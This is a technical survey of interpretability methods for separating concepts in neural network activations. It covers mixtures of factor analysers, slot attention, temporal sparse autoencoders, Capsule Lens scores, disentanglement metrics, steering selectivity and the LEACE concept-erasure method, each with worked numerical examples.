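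The steering experiments moved activations towards the centres of regions, and another language model rated the resulting text for fluency and for how well it matched the concept. The median score was roughly double that of sparse autoencoders in Gemma and about a third higher in Llama, although one of Llama's two layers was an exception. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any of the unsupervised methods.

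The gain in interpretability is harder to judge because the two methods were scored differently. On average, 96% of a mixture's decomposition counted as interpretable, compared with 29% for sparse autoencoders. A mixture describes each activation with only two parts, a centre and an offset from it. The offset counted as interpretable if the activation's neighbours in the region shared a concept with it, whereas each of a sparse autoencoder's many features had to match an existing written description.

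### One partition or many regions

The methods differ in what they assume about the activation space.

| | Grouped autoencoder | Neighbour distance minimisation | Mixture of factor analysers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts that describe one activation | A few groups out of thousands | All the subspaces | Usually one region |
| Angles between subspaces | Any | Right angles only | Any |
| Dimensions of each part | Up to a fixed limit, with a penalty on unused ones | Learned, in blocks of 32 or more | Fixed in advance, at ten in the large models |

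Orthogonal subspaces make it easy to replace one part of an activation without changing the others, but few of them fit. GPT-2's 768 dimensions can hold at most 24 subspaces of 32 dimensions. A yes-or-no concept such as tense would take up a small part of one subspace, which would also hold other information. Huang and Hahn acknowledge this and suggest starting from smaller blocks, which would take more computing power.

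A mixture can have far more subspaces, but it doesn't naturally represent concepts that combine freely. If the centres alone had to distinguish every combination of 15 yes-or-no concepts, the mixture would need $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ regions. The offsets within a region could represent most of these concepts instead, but the region's ten dimensions limit how many can vary separately.

Ten dimensions may also be too many for a region that contains one word in slightly different contexts and too few for one that covers a broad topic. A fixed number keeps training manageable, but it prevents the method from revealing how many dimensions a concept needs.

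### A concept whose direction changes with context

All of these methods have difficulty with a concept whose direction depends on another concept. Suppose the activation is $(t, 2s, ts)$, where $t$ is again tense (1 for past, −1 otherwise) and $s$ is sentiment (1 for negative, −1 otherwise).

| Sentence | Activation |
|---|---|
| Past, negative | (1, 2, 1) |
| Present, negative | (−1, 2, −1) |
| Past, not negative | (1, −2, −1) |
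| Present, not negative | (−1, −2, 1) |

The step from present to past is (2, 0, 2) in negative sentences and (2, 0, −2) in the others. These two steps are at right angles, so tense takes two dimensions across all the sentences, though it takes only one within either group.

No subspace contains all the information about tense without also revealing sentiment. The first number gives the tense and reveals nothing about sentiment, but multiplying the other two gives $2t$, which also reveals the tense. The plane of the first and third numbers contains all the information about tense, but multiplying those two numbers gives the sentiment. A linear probe would miss both problems because it can't multiply the numbers together.

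The merging rule in neighbour distance minimisation would also miss them if each number began as its own subspace. The rule compares two subspaces at a time. If the four kinds of sentence are equally common, any two of the three numbers are independent, although all three together are dependent.

A mixture with two regions does better. Sentiment creates the largest distances, so the mixture would put negative sentences in one region and the rest in the other, and each region's subspace would follow the local direction of tense. But the mixture doesn't indicate that the two directions represent the same concept, or which end of each is the past, so someone would have to match them using labels. The regions also depend on the sizes of the effects. If the activation were $(t, s, 2ts)$, as in the earlier example, one region would hold the sentences in which $t$ and $s$ agree and the other those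 in which they differ, and moving along the direction in either region would change both concepts.

Huang and Hahn found a subspace in GPT-2 that encodes repetition when the current token is fairly rare and has appeared before, and otherwise encodes the token's identity. The model may reuse the same dimensions for different purposes, but Huang and Hahn suspect that their method may have failed to separate two subspaces.

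Shafran and colleagues found better evidence for local subspaces when they compared their mixtures with a single factor analyser for the whole activation space. The two did equally well at locating a city's continent, country and language. For the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, however, the single analyser reached only 35% in Gemma, compared with 80% for the mixture. One would expect this gap if the direction for the position changed from region to region. But the mixture had at least 100 regions, and the single analyser had only as many dimensions as one of them, so it may have done worse simply because it had too few directions.

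## Location: what images offer for separating concepts and text often does not

Researchers who split a language model's activations often have little to work with besides the activation values. Those who work with images can usually also use location, because most things in a picture occupy a region of it. For example, a person can outline a lamp in a picture but not the irony in a paragraph. Location makes it easier to label concepts in images, check what a unit responds to and divide a scene into parts. It doesn't help with some visual concepts, because they have no location.

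### What a region makes possible

Researchers can check a unit in an image network directly against a labelled region, or mask. Suppose a lamp covers 1,000 pixels of a photograph, and a unit is strongly active over 1,200 pixels, 800 of them on the lamp. Together the two regions cover 1,400 pixels, so the overlap is 800/1,400, or 57%. If the overlap is high across thousands of photographs, the unit is active where there are lamps and rarely anywhere else. This check doesn't require a trained probe, which could memorise the answers.

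However, the overlap doesn't test containment, because other units may hold the lamp too.

A concept confined to one region of an image is also easy to change without altering the rest. Pahde and colleagues added timestamps to photographs without changing the skin lesions in them, whereas adding "not" to a sentence changes its meaning, its length and often its grammar.

However, many visual concepts have no outline. Rudin and colleagues point out that a scene's concepts include its weather and materials as well as its objects, and a painting's style or a photograph's mood has no outline either. Rain is visible in the sky, the pavement, the umbrellas and the light, so a mask for it would cover most of the picture and do little to identify which unit represents rain.

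### How slot attention divides a scene

Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, introduced a method that separates the objects in a picture without labels. An ordinary image network first turns the picture into feature vectors $x_1, \dots, x_N$, one for each position, and information about the position is added to each vector. Slot attention then summarises these vectors in a few others, $s_1, \dots, s_K$, called slots, each of which ideally represents one object. The slots start as random draws from a single normal distribution with a learned mean and spread. The method then runs four steps, which Locatello and colleagues repeated three times in training.

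1. Compare every position with every slot. The score is $M_{ij} = \langle k(x_i), q(s_j) \rangle / \sqrt{D}$, where $k$ and $q$ are learned linear maps into a common space of $D$ dimensions.
2. Divide each position among the slots, in shares that add up to 1:

$$\text{share}_{ij} = \frac{e^{M_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{M_{il}}}$$

3. For each slot, average the features of all positions (after another learned linear map), weighted by the slot's shares.
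4. Combine this average with the slot's previous value, using a small learned network, to get the new value.

The second step is mostly responsible for the separation, because giving one slot a larger share of a position leaves less for the others. In ordinary attention, each slot's shares add up to 1 over the positions, so every slot could concentrate on the same large object.

A small example has two positions on a red cube, each with features (1, 0), and two on a blue ball, each with features (0, 1). The learned maps multiply every dot product by 10, and each new slot equals its weighted average.

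| | First slot | Second slot | First slot's share of each cube position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.6) | 88% |
| After one round | (0.88, 0.12) | (0.12, 0.88) | 99.95% |
| After two rounds | (1.00, 0.00) | (0.00, 1.00) | over 99.99% |

A slight difference between the two slots at the start grows into a nearly complete division. The starting values are random because slots that started at the same point would receive the same shares and stay identical.

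In the version without labels, the slots match objects because of the training task, not these steps alone. A decoder turns each slot separately into a picture and a mask, scales the masks to add up to 1 at every pixel, and sums the masked pictures. Training then reduces the difference between the result and the original image.

Locatello and colleagues compared the masks with the true outlines of the objects, using a score that is 0% for a random division and 100% for a perfect one. The table shows the results on three sets of computer-generated scenes.

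| Scenes | Slot attention | An ordinary network in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Up to six solid objects | 98.8% | 60.4% |
| Flat coloured shapes | 91.3% | 60.3% |
| Three block figures | 99.5% | 25.1% |

The last score for slot attention leaves out one of five training runs, in which the model divided the images into stripes. Colour mattered only for some scenes. The score for solid objects stayed at 98.5% in greyscale, while a set of white shapes on black gave only 69.4%. A model trained on up to six objects also worked well on ten when it had more slots. In another test, the model only had to predict each object's properties from the slots, and the slots' attention still outlined the objects fairly well (78%).

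All of these scenes have plain backgrounds, and Locatello and colleagues expected trouble with complicated backgrounds and textures. The method also separates objects rather than concepts. Every slot uses the same format, so any slot can hold any object, along with its shape, colour, material and size. If a scene contains a red cube and a red ball, "red" is in two slots, mixed with a shape in each. Someone who wants a separate part for redness still has to find it within the slots.

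### Words have positions, but many concepts do not

Some concepts in text also have a location. The name "Paris" is a single word, and the "ed" in "played" marks the past tense. But no particular letters in "went" mark the tense, and sentiment can depend on words that are far apart, as in "The plot was not bad, just endless."

| Text so far | Sentiment of the latest word alone | Sentiment of the text so far |
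|---|---|---|
| The plot was | None | Unknown |
| The plot was not | Slightly negative | Probably negative |
| The plot was not bad | Negative | Mildly positive |
| The plot was not bad, just | None | Uncertain, with a complaint likely |
| The plot was not bad, just endless | Negative | Negative |

The table shows what a reader could infer at each point, and a model that reads from left to right has the same words available. No set of words can be marked "negative" the way a mask marks a lamp in an image. If we mark only "bad", the label fits the word but not the phrase. If we mark the whole sentence, the label also covers a point where the text is mildly positive.

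Irony can depend on more than one sentence. In "We waited three hours in the rain. Lovely.", "Lovely" is ironic only because of the sentence before it. Because attention reaches only backwards, a mask over all the words that make the text ironic would include activations from the first sentence, which can't represent the irony yet.

The activation at the last token may hold the sentiment, topic, tense and irony of the whole text so far, along with whatever helps to predict the next token. A probe may find all of these concepts there, but their positions in the text no longer help to separate them. Similarly, when an image model reduces a photograph to a single embedding, a lamp in the photograph no longer has an outline in the embedding. Images have the greatest advantage in models that keep a separate vector for each position, though even there attention can mix information from the whole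 picture into each vector.

### Early attempts to carry image methods over to text

In 2021, two studies tested whether methods designed for images would work on text. Zhang, Prokhorov and Shareghi (2021), in *Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement of Text*, used variational autoencoders, which compress each input into a few numbers, add noise and rebuild the input from the result. Training maximises

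$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(x \mid z)\right] - \beta \, D_{KL}\big(q(z \mid x) \,\|\, p(z)\big)$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of the text $x$ from the numbers $z$. The second, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes departures from a fixed distribution in which the numbers are all independent. Researchers hoped this pressure towards independence would give each factor behind the data its own number.

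Zhang and colleagues generated 720,000 sentences from three templates, such as "in [year], [name] was a [occupation] in [city]", so that they would know the true factors. A second dataset used a small vocabulary in varied sentence structures. Many of its sentences lacked some factors, such as an adverb, whereas the standard image datasets include every factor in every picture.

Text decoders often ignore the compressed numbers because they produce a sentence one word at a time and can predict each word fairly well from the preceding ones. On the sentences about occupations, the standard version with $\beta = 1$ made real use of only 0.4 of its four numbers on average. Reducing $\beta$ to 0.2 helped, but also weakened the pressure meant to separate the factors.

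It was also unclear how to measure success. Zhang and colleagues built two ideal representations by hand, neither of which mixed factors. The first used one number for each factor and the second used two. Three of six published measures of disentanglement gave both a perfect 100. Another gave 81 to the first and 6 to the second, and one gave less than 5 to both. With the trained models, the differences between methods were small compared with the variation between training runs, as in the earlier large study of image models. A model that favoured sparse codes did best on the sentences about occupations but worse than a plain autoencoder on the varied structures.

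A final test used strings of four symbols, such as "A9 B17 C13 D3". In an ideal model, replacing the numbers in one string's code with those in another's, one at a time, would change one symbol at a time. The two best models changed only the first symbol, or only the first two. These failures can't be due only to a lack of location, since each symbol had a fixed position. The decoder's tendency to rely on preceding words is a more likely cause, although Zhang and colleagues left this question for later work.

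*Inducing Meaningful Units from Character Sequences with Slot Attention* (Behjati and Henderson, 2021) applies slot attention to sentences given as strings of characters. Behjati and Henderson hoped that "she played basketball" would be split into separate slots for "she", "play", "-ed", "basket" and "-ball". The original method didn't work very well, partly because language has far more kinds of unit than toy scenes have kinds of object. So they gave each of 64 slots its own learned starting point, fixed the amount of noise to limit how much a slot could hold, and added a penalty that closed unneeded slots.

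The slots held pairs of characters early in training and groups of three later. Eventually "cooking" was split into two slots, one for "cook" and one for "ing". To test the slots, Behjati and Henderson trained a classifier to identify from them the units found by two standard word-splitting programs. On a score that penalizes both missed and wrong units, with a maximum of 1, the trained slots reached 0.71 to 0.83 across five languages, compared with 0.10 to 0.23 for untrained ones.

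The method worked for the parts of language that have a location. Each slot covered neighbouring characters even though the training didn't require it, and most slots also came to cover a particular part of the sentence. Behjati and Henderson attribute the grouping to characters correlating most strongly with their neighbours. But a slot for "-ed" doesn't capture the past tense, because it misses "went" and would include the "-ed" in "a talented child", which has nothing to do with past time.

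Both studies trained small models from scratch. Since 2023, much of the work on text has instead tried to decompose the activations of existing large models, mostly with sparse autoencoders. These usually treat each activation as if it came from a separate text, so they don't use token order, the kind of location that text does have.

### Using the order of the tokens

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, showed what a standard sparse autoencoder assumes about that order. Its training objective adds up a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty $R$ for each token. Minimising such a sum is the same as looking for the most probable strengths $z_1, \dots, z_T$ under the assumption that

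$$P(z_1, \dots, z_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\lambda R(z_t)}$$

Because this formula is a product with one factor per token, the feature strengths at one token are independent of those at the next. A feature for tax law would be no more likely to be active at a given word if it had been active for the previous three pages. The formula also implies that the number of active features has the same distribution at the start of a document as at the end.

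Activations from two language models fit neither assumption. Their dimension, a rough guide to how many concepts they involve, rose steadily with position in the text. A weighted sum of the preceding 500 tokens' activations could also account for up to 80% of the variance of the current one. That figure is a little less striking than it sounds, because the weights are chosen using the current activation, which is easier than predicting it. But it is still far above the 22% or so that 500 random directions would account for in an activation with 2,304 numbers, the size used by Gemma 2 2B.

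Under the assumption, a sparse autoencoder can still find a feature that stays active for a whole page, but training doesn't reward this. According to *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the signal along a feature's direction continues in the tokens after the feature has been active, and it fades more slowly in natural documents than in shuffled ones. Earlier feature strengths also helped to rebuild later activations, but not when they came from shuffled documents.

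Lubana and colleagues proposed splitting each activation into a part that the context can supply and a part that is new:

$$f_t \approx D z_t^{\text{pred}} + D z_t^{\text{new}}$$

An attention step computes the predictable strengths $z_t^{\text{pred}}$ as a weighted average of encoded earlier activations, with weights that depend on the current activation. The method subtracts $D z_t^{\text{pred}}$ from the current activation and passes the remainder to an ordinary sparse autoencoder, which produces $z_t^{\text{new}}$. The method requires sparsity and assumes independence from token to token only for $z_t^{\text{new}}$.

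To see what each part captured, they separated a text's activations into slow and fast changes, much as an audio filter separates bass from treble. The table shows how closely the strengths matched the slow changes and the fast changes, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Changes in the activations | Standard sparse autoencoders | Predictable part | Novel part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.35 to 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
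| Fast | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.75 |

In stories, the predictable part stayed similar across the tokens of an event and changed when the next event began. In chats, it separated the user's words from the assistant's. The new method as a whole reconstructed activations about as well as standard sparse autoencoders.

The evidence on grammar is weaker. Lubana and colleagues compared 50 sentences like "The old man the boat", in which "man" turns out to be a verb meaning "to crew", with unambiguous versions like "The sailors man the boat". For the predictable part, the similarities between the subject, verb and object were almost the same in both versions, which was not true for standard sparse autoencoders. They took this as a sign that the predictable part tracks the correct structure. But an average over earlier tokens could produce much the same result, because it changes slowly whatever the grammar.

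The split also doesn't give each concept its own part. The predictable strengths aren't sparse, so topic, speaker and event may all be mixed in them. The paper gives short descriptions of single features only for the novel part. Training could fail, especially in Llama models, where the novel part sometimes produced the whole reconstruction. In a late Llama layer, the predictable part no longer dominated, perhaps because late layers discard context that the next token doesn't need.

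Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the features sparse and used the order of the tokens to sort them into two groups. The first 20% of the dictionary is for high-level features, which should stay similar from one token to the next, and the rest is for low-level ones, which can change freely. The high-level features first have to rebuild the activation as well as they can alone, and the low-level ones help with what is left. A further term in the objective compares the high-level strengths $z$ at neighbouring tokens:

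$$-\log \frac{e^{s(z_t^{(i)},\, z_{t-1}^{(i)})}}{\sum_j e^{s(z_t^{(i)},\, z_{t-1}^{(j)})}}$$

Here $s$ is the cosine similarity, $i$ is the current passage, and $j$ runs over all passages in the batch. The term is small when a token's strengths are more similar to those of the previous token than to those from other passages. Without the comparison to other passages, the objective could be satisfied by high-level features that never change.

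On exam questions, the new features were better than those of other sparse autoencoders for predicting a question's subject area and which question a token came from, and about as good for predicting parts of speech. Reconstruction was only slightly worse. Steering with the high-level features changed a text's topic and kept the text more coherent than steering with other sparse autoencoders did. Strong steering with those other autoencoders often made the model repeat a word.

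Bhalla and colleagues also varied the training in Pythia-160M. The table shows the resulting change in accuracy, in percentage points, for probes that used five features.

| Change to the training | Subject area | Which question | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with a random earlier token instead of the previous one | −2 | +11 | −10 |
| Penalise differences between neighbours, without comparing passages | −7 | −10 | +1 |

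The comparison with other passages clearly matters, but the two labels on which the method does best stay the same throughout a question, so the tests favor features that stay constant, as the training objective does. The method separates features that change slowly from those that change quickly, which only partly matches the difference between meaning and grammar. In "The plot was not bad, just endless", the sentiment changes twice within a few words, and the objective would penalize a high-level sentiment feature for following those changes. A writer's language or formatting could count as high-level because it stays the same. When Bhalla and colleagues spliced texts together, some features stayed active after the subject had changed, probably because the model's activations still contained information about the earlier text.

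Later papers question whether neighbouring tokens are the right thing to compare. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports that features for concepts are often active at scattered positions instead of varying smoothly from token to token, so it trains on the average activation over a span of text. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) argues that temporal sparse autoencoders favour surface features because they still learn to reconstruct one token at a time. Averaging should suit a topic or general tone, but it would blur sentiment that changes halfway through a sentence.

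### Capsule Lens and the choice of samples

If location helps, concepts with a definite place should be easier to separate than those without one. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *Capsule Lens*, compared word-based concepts, labelled meanings and image concepts using the same measure. They took 50 activations for each concept and fitted a region that they call a capsule:

$$\left\{ x : 1 - \frac{\langle x, a \rangle}{\lVert x \rVert} \le s, \;\; n_{\text{low}} \le \lVert x \rVert \le n_{\text{high}} \right\}$$

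The unit vector $a$ points in the average direction of the 50 activations. The numbers $s$, $n_{\text{low}}$ and $n_{\text{high}}$ make the capsule just large enough to hold all 50. The capsule is a cone with its tip and far end cut off.

They then tested the capsule on new samples. The disentanglement score is $\rho^+/(\rho^+ + \rho^-)$, where $\rho^+$ is the share of samples with the concept that fall inside the capsule and $\rho^-$ is the share of samples without the concept that do. A score of 1 means that no samples without the concept fall inside, and 0.5 means that both kinds fall inside equally often. The last column of the table is calculated from the average scores.

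| Concepts | Samples with the concept inside | Score | Samples without it inside, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particular words or groups of words | 95% | 0.786 | 26% |
| Terms in maths problems, such as units | 93% | 0.607 | 60% |
| Labelled meanings | 94% | 0.566 | 72% |
| Image concepts, highest-scoring component | 94% | 0.551 | 77% |
| Image concepts, lowest-scoring component | 94% | 0.503 | 93% |

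The text results come from Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the image results come from CLIP and two models that combine images with text. Within text, particular words separate better than labelled meanings, as the argument from location predicts. A word has an exact position, and its identity is in the activation from the start. A labelled meaning covers many different words, so its activations have less in common.

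The results for images seem to contradict the argument, since objects with clear outlines score lowest of all, but a difference in the samples could explain this. Tang and colleagues cut each text passage off at the relevant word and used the activation there, whereas for images they used whole photographs. They chose the 100 photographs with the largest labelled boxes, but the median box still covered only 30% of the picture, and the rest of the picture also affects the activation. An equivalent test for text would be to look for the word "dog" in an activation that summarises a paragraph with a dog somewhere in it.

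The labels probably lower the image scores too. The list of 1,000 visual concepts includes both "zebra" and "zebras", so a picture of zebras with only one of these labels could count as a sample that lacks the other concept. The list also includes "funny", "behind" and "ready", which have boxes drawn for them but don't refer to a clear region of an image.

A concept can also have its own direction and still get a low score. Suppose a concept moves every activation slightly along one direction, while everything else moves them much further along many others. A linear probe could read the concept perfectly, but a capsule wide enough to hold all the concept's samples would also include most other samples. Tang and colleagues also measure angles from the origin without first subtracting the average activation, so any component that all activations share makes the cones overlap. This may be why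 the scores for CLIP are so low, even though Uselis and colleagues found nearly orthogonal directions for different concepts in models of this kind.

A single outlier can also widen the whole capsule. When Tang and colleagues set the limits to exclude the most extreme 20% of samples, the score rose by 0.17 for labelled meanings, 0.14 for words and 0.06 for images, but the capsules missed about a third more of the new samples that did have the concept.

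The changes with depth are more informative than the averages, because the samples stay the same from layer to layer. In several image encoders, the score rose sharply towards the last layers. In the language model it generally fell, most of all for particular words. The training goals probably explain this difference. CLIP learns to match the final embedding of a picture with its caption, so its last layers have to represent what the picture shows. A language model's last layers have to predict the next token, and the identity of the current word may matter little for that.

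A word with a clear position in the text can still have more than one meaning. Tang and colleagues found two clusters among the activations for "church", one for the institution and one for the building, and steering towards either changed what the model wrote. A capsule for the word would include both meanings. Each labelled meaning also belongs to a particular word in the text, so the comparison leaves out concepts that depend on a whole passage, such as irony and overall sentiment, for which location should help least.

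## Separate and independent: testing whether one concept can be changed alone

A concept can have its own place in an activation and still be hard to change on its own. Researchers can test the part meant to carry the concept in three ways, and it can pass one test but fail another. They can read the concept from that part, remove the part and check whether a probe can still find the concept in the rest, or change the part and see what happens to the model's output.

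Suppose an activation is $(t, t, s)$, where $t$ is the tense and $s$ the sentiment, so the model stores the tense twice. Later layers choose the verb form from the second number and set the tone of the text from the third number plus half of the second.

| Part tested | Can a probe read the tense from it? | Does removing it remove the tense? | What changes in the output if the part changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
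| First number | Yes | No | Nothing |
| Second number | Yes | No | Verb form and tone |
| First and second numbers | Yes | Yes | Verb form and tone |

The first two numbers together contain all the information about tense and none about sentiment, so they meet both conditions for disentanglement, containment and isolation. Changing them still alters the tone because a later layer mixes the two concepts again. Testing how the model uses an activation therefore requires making a change while the model runs, since reading and removal test only what information the activation contains.

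### Disentanglement, completeness and informativeness

The most common scores for learned features belong to the reading test. Eastwood and Williams introduced them in 2018 for models of images. For each concept, a researcher trains a classifier on all the features and records how much each feature contributes to its predictions. Let $R_{ij}$ be the importance of feature $i$ for concept $j$, scaled so that the importances for each concept add up to 1, and let $P_{ij}$ be feature $i$'s importances rescaled to add up to 1 over the concepts. With $K$ concepts and $F$ features,

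$$D_i = 1 + \sum_j P_{ij} \log_K P_{ij}, \qquad C_j = 1 + \sum_i R_{ij} \log_F R_{ij}$$

The disentanglement $D_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ matters for a single concept and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The completeness $C_j$ is 1 if a single feature carries concept $j$ and 0 if all the features carry it equally. The following example has four features and two concepts.

| | Importance for tense | Importance for sentiment | Disentanglement |
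|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Feature 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |
| Feature 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Feature 4 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| **Completeness** | 0.24 | 0.64 | |

Three of the four features are perfectly disentangled, but tense has low completeness because three features share it. Informativeness is the accuracy of a classifier that uses all the features. It could be 100% here, since it doesn't depend on how information is distributed among the features. Explicitness, a measure added later, is high if a simple classifier can reach that accuracy.

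Disentanglement corresponds roughly to isolation. Completeness is stricter than containment, because a concept could be fully contained in ten features and still score low for being spread across them. The completeness score also depends on the size of the dictionary. A concept that ten features share equally scores 0 if the dictionary has only those ten features, but 0.76 if it has 16,384.

### Four known concepts

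Mueller and colleagues tested whether good scores of this kind predict good steering. They generated sentences that varied in voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They set the correlation between the science domain and positive sentiment in the training data to chosen values between 0 and 1 by repeating sentences that had both. The two were uncorrelated in the 1,007 test sentences.

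Mueller and colleagues took activations from two models, the very small Pythia-70M and the larger Gemma-2-2B, and trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on them. Two were the standard ReLU and top-k versions. A third, SpADE, allows for more varied arrangements of concepts. The fourth, the sparse shift autoencoder, works on the difference between the activations for two sentences. Concepts the sentences share cancel out, and earlier work had proved that sparse differences can identify the concepts that change. For comparison, they also used public autoencoders trained on ordinary text, and linear probes trained with labels.

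They first found the single feature that correlated best with each concept, then averaged these correlations to get a score. Probes scored highest until the correlation between the science and positive labels in training reached 0.9. The scores for probes and SpADE held steady up to a label correlation of 0.5 and then declined. The score for sparse shift autoencoders stayed about the same even at 1, as the theory predicts. The sparse shift autoencoders used the last layer and the other methods used a middle layer, so the comparison isn't quite even.

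Every kind of autoencoder scored high on disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness, unlike the models' raw activations. Most features carried one concept, but completeness was low because concepts were spread over many features. When Mueller and colleagues limited how many features a probe could use, it usually needed about ten to nearly match its best performance. With ReLU autoencoders, fifty were still not enough. One likely reason is that the ReLU autoencoders were barely sparse, with about half of their entries active at a time, compared with about 2% or less for top-k autoencoders.

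### Steering one concept and measuring the others

Based on these scores, Mueller and colleagues expected steering a feature to leave other concepts unchanged. They thought that if steering failed, it would be because it changed the feature's own concept too little, since other features also represented that concept.

For each value of each concept, such as "past" for tense, they took the feature that correlated with it best and set it to five times its highest activation in the training data. A probe on the model's last layer then measured the change in the log-odds of every value. Let $\Delta_{ij}$ be the change in value $j$ when they steer the feature for value $i$. Their two scores are

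$$\text{selectivity}_i = \frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_j |\Delta_{ij}|}, \qquad \text{independence}_i = \frac{|\Delta_{ii}|}{\sum_j |\Delta_{ji}|}$$

where $j$ runs over the values of the other concepts only. Selectivity compares a feature's intended effect with all its side effects. Independence compares the effect of a value's own feature with the effects that other concepts' features have on it. A score of 1 means that the wanted effect is as large as all the unwanted ones put together, and a perfect feature would have no upper limit.

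| Autoencoder | Correlation in training | Selectivity, Pythia | Selectivity, Gemma | Independence, Pythia | Independence, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Top-k | 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Top-k | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.72 |

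These averages are all below 1, but the best single features had a selectivity of up to 1.29 and an independence of up to 1.67, so some concepts can be steered fairly cleanly. A higher correlation between concepts in the training data had no consistent effect. Sparse shift autoencoders, which performed best with correlated concepts in the reading test, had no clear advantage in steering.

The ratios make the side effects look somewhat worse than they are, because the sum in the denominator covers seven to nine values. A shift in tense also counts twice, once towards the past and once away from the present. If a feature moved every value equally, its selectivity would be only a little over 0.1. At a selectivity of 0.29, the average side effect is roughly 40% to 50% as large as the intended effect, and at 0.84 it is about 15%. The larger side effect would be a serious problem for anyone who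 wants to change only the sentiment of a text, but the smaller one might be tolerable.

The choice of feature doesn't explain the result. Arad and co-workers found in 2025 that the features that detect a concept in the input are mostly different from those that control it in the output. Mueller and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the features that had the greatest influence on the final probe. The effects were larger, but selectivity was slightly lower. The strength of the steering may matter more. Steering at five times a feature's highest activation takes the model well outside its normal range, and weaker steering might have had fewer side effects relative to its strength.

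In one example, Gemma was steered towards science and continued the opening "Once upon a time," with a story about a girl with a rare genetic disorder. When the autoencoder was trained on data in which science and positive sentiment always occurred together, the girl had a heart condition and was also "brave". One would expect such data to produce this mixture of science and positive sentiment, but a single pair of texts is weak evidence.

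### Why separate features can have joint effects

A natural explanation for the side effects is that features interfere with each other's operation. To test this, Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once and compared the result with the sum of their separate effects:

$$\Delta(\text{both}) = \Delta(\text{first}) + \Delta(\text{second})$$

The sums predicted the joint effects almost perfectly ($R^2$ between 0.98 and 1.00 in every case). Mueller and colleagues call such features disjoint and conclude that they operate in separate subspaces, even though each affects several concepts.

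In the example at the start of the section, the axes for the second and third numbers of $(t, t, s)$ are at right angles, but the tone depends on both numbers.

| Change to the activation | Effect on verb form | Effect on tone |
|---|---|---|
| Second number + 1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Third number + 1 | 0 | +1 |
| Both | +1 | +1.5 |

The last row is exactly the sum of the other two, yet the tense feature still changes the tone because the direction the later layer uses to read tone isn't orthogonal to the tense feature's direction.

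Additive effects are weaker evidence of separate subspaces than the word "disjoint" suggests. If later layers only computed weighted sums, any two features would have additive effects, including two that pointed in almost the same direction. The result does rule out interactions between features as the cause of the side effects. It also means the side effects are predictable, so they could in principle be cancelled. In the example, raising the second number by 1 and lowering the third by 0.5 changes the verb form and leaves the tone as it was. Poor selectivity in a dictionary's features doesn't prove that the model's concepts can't be changed separately, since a better combination of directions may exist.

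### Several subspaces for the same concept

The removal test is harder when a concept has no single subspace to remove. In the activation $(t, t, s)$, for example, the first number, the second number and their average each give the tense exactly, so a probe could learn to use any of them.

Naowarat and colleagues compared five ways of estimating a concept's subspace, using BERT's vectors for short biographies with two genders and 28 professions.

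- **Logistic regression** uses the weight vectors of an ordinary linear probe.
- **Linear discriminant analysis** looks for directions in which the classes differ most compared with the spread within each class.
- **Class averages** takes the subspace that the average activations of the classes span.
- **Covariance** takes the directions in which the activations vary together with the labels.
- **LEACE**, which Belrose and co-workers designed in 2023 for erasing concepts, also starts from the covariance but first rescales the activations to vary equally in every direction.

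They estimated each subspace on one set of biographies, trained the probes on a second and tested them on a third. The table gives each concept's probe accuracy inside and outside its estimated subspace.

| Method | Gender, inside | Gender, outside | Profession, inside | Profession, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 99.3% | 98.7% | 77.7% | 63.8% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 99.3% | 99.0% | 76.0% | 63.0% |
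| Class averages | 99.2% | 58.2% | 72.2% | 29.8% |
| Covariance | 99.1% | 58.6% | 72.0% | 30.0% |
| LEACE | 99.3% | 58.6% | 76.0% | 30.0% |

Always guessing the most common answer would be 53.5% accurate for gender and 30.0% for profession. All five methods find a direction from which a probe can read gender almost perfectly, but removing that direction works for only three of them. Naowarat and colleagues point out that if a concept can be read equally well from several subspaces, the angles and shapes measured in one may not hold in another.

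The formula for LEACE explains its row in the table. For a concept with two classes, let $\delta$ be the difference between their average activations and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the activations. Apart from a constant, LEACE replaces each activation $f$ with

$$f' = f - \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} f}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta}\, \delta$$

The fraction is a probe's output, and LEACE subtracts that multiple of $\delta$. The probe direction is the same one that linear discriminant analysis finds, so the two methods detect concepts equally well. The covariance method also removes $\delta$, but by deleting the activations' entire component along it. Linear probes can learn the same information from the activations after either erasure, so measurements of the remaining information are the same for both. LEACE's advantage is that it changes the activations less.

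After the subtraction, the two classes have the same average activation, so a linear probe trained on the same texts can't achieve a lower loss than it would by ignoring the activation. This guarantee covers only linear probes. In the earlier example with activations $(t, 2s, ts)$, LEACE would remove the first number, but multiplying the other two would still reveal the tense. The guarantee also covers only the data used to compute $\delta$ and $\Sigma$.

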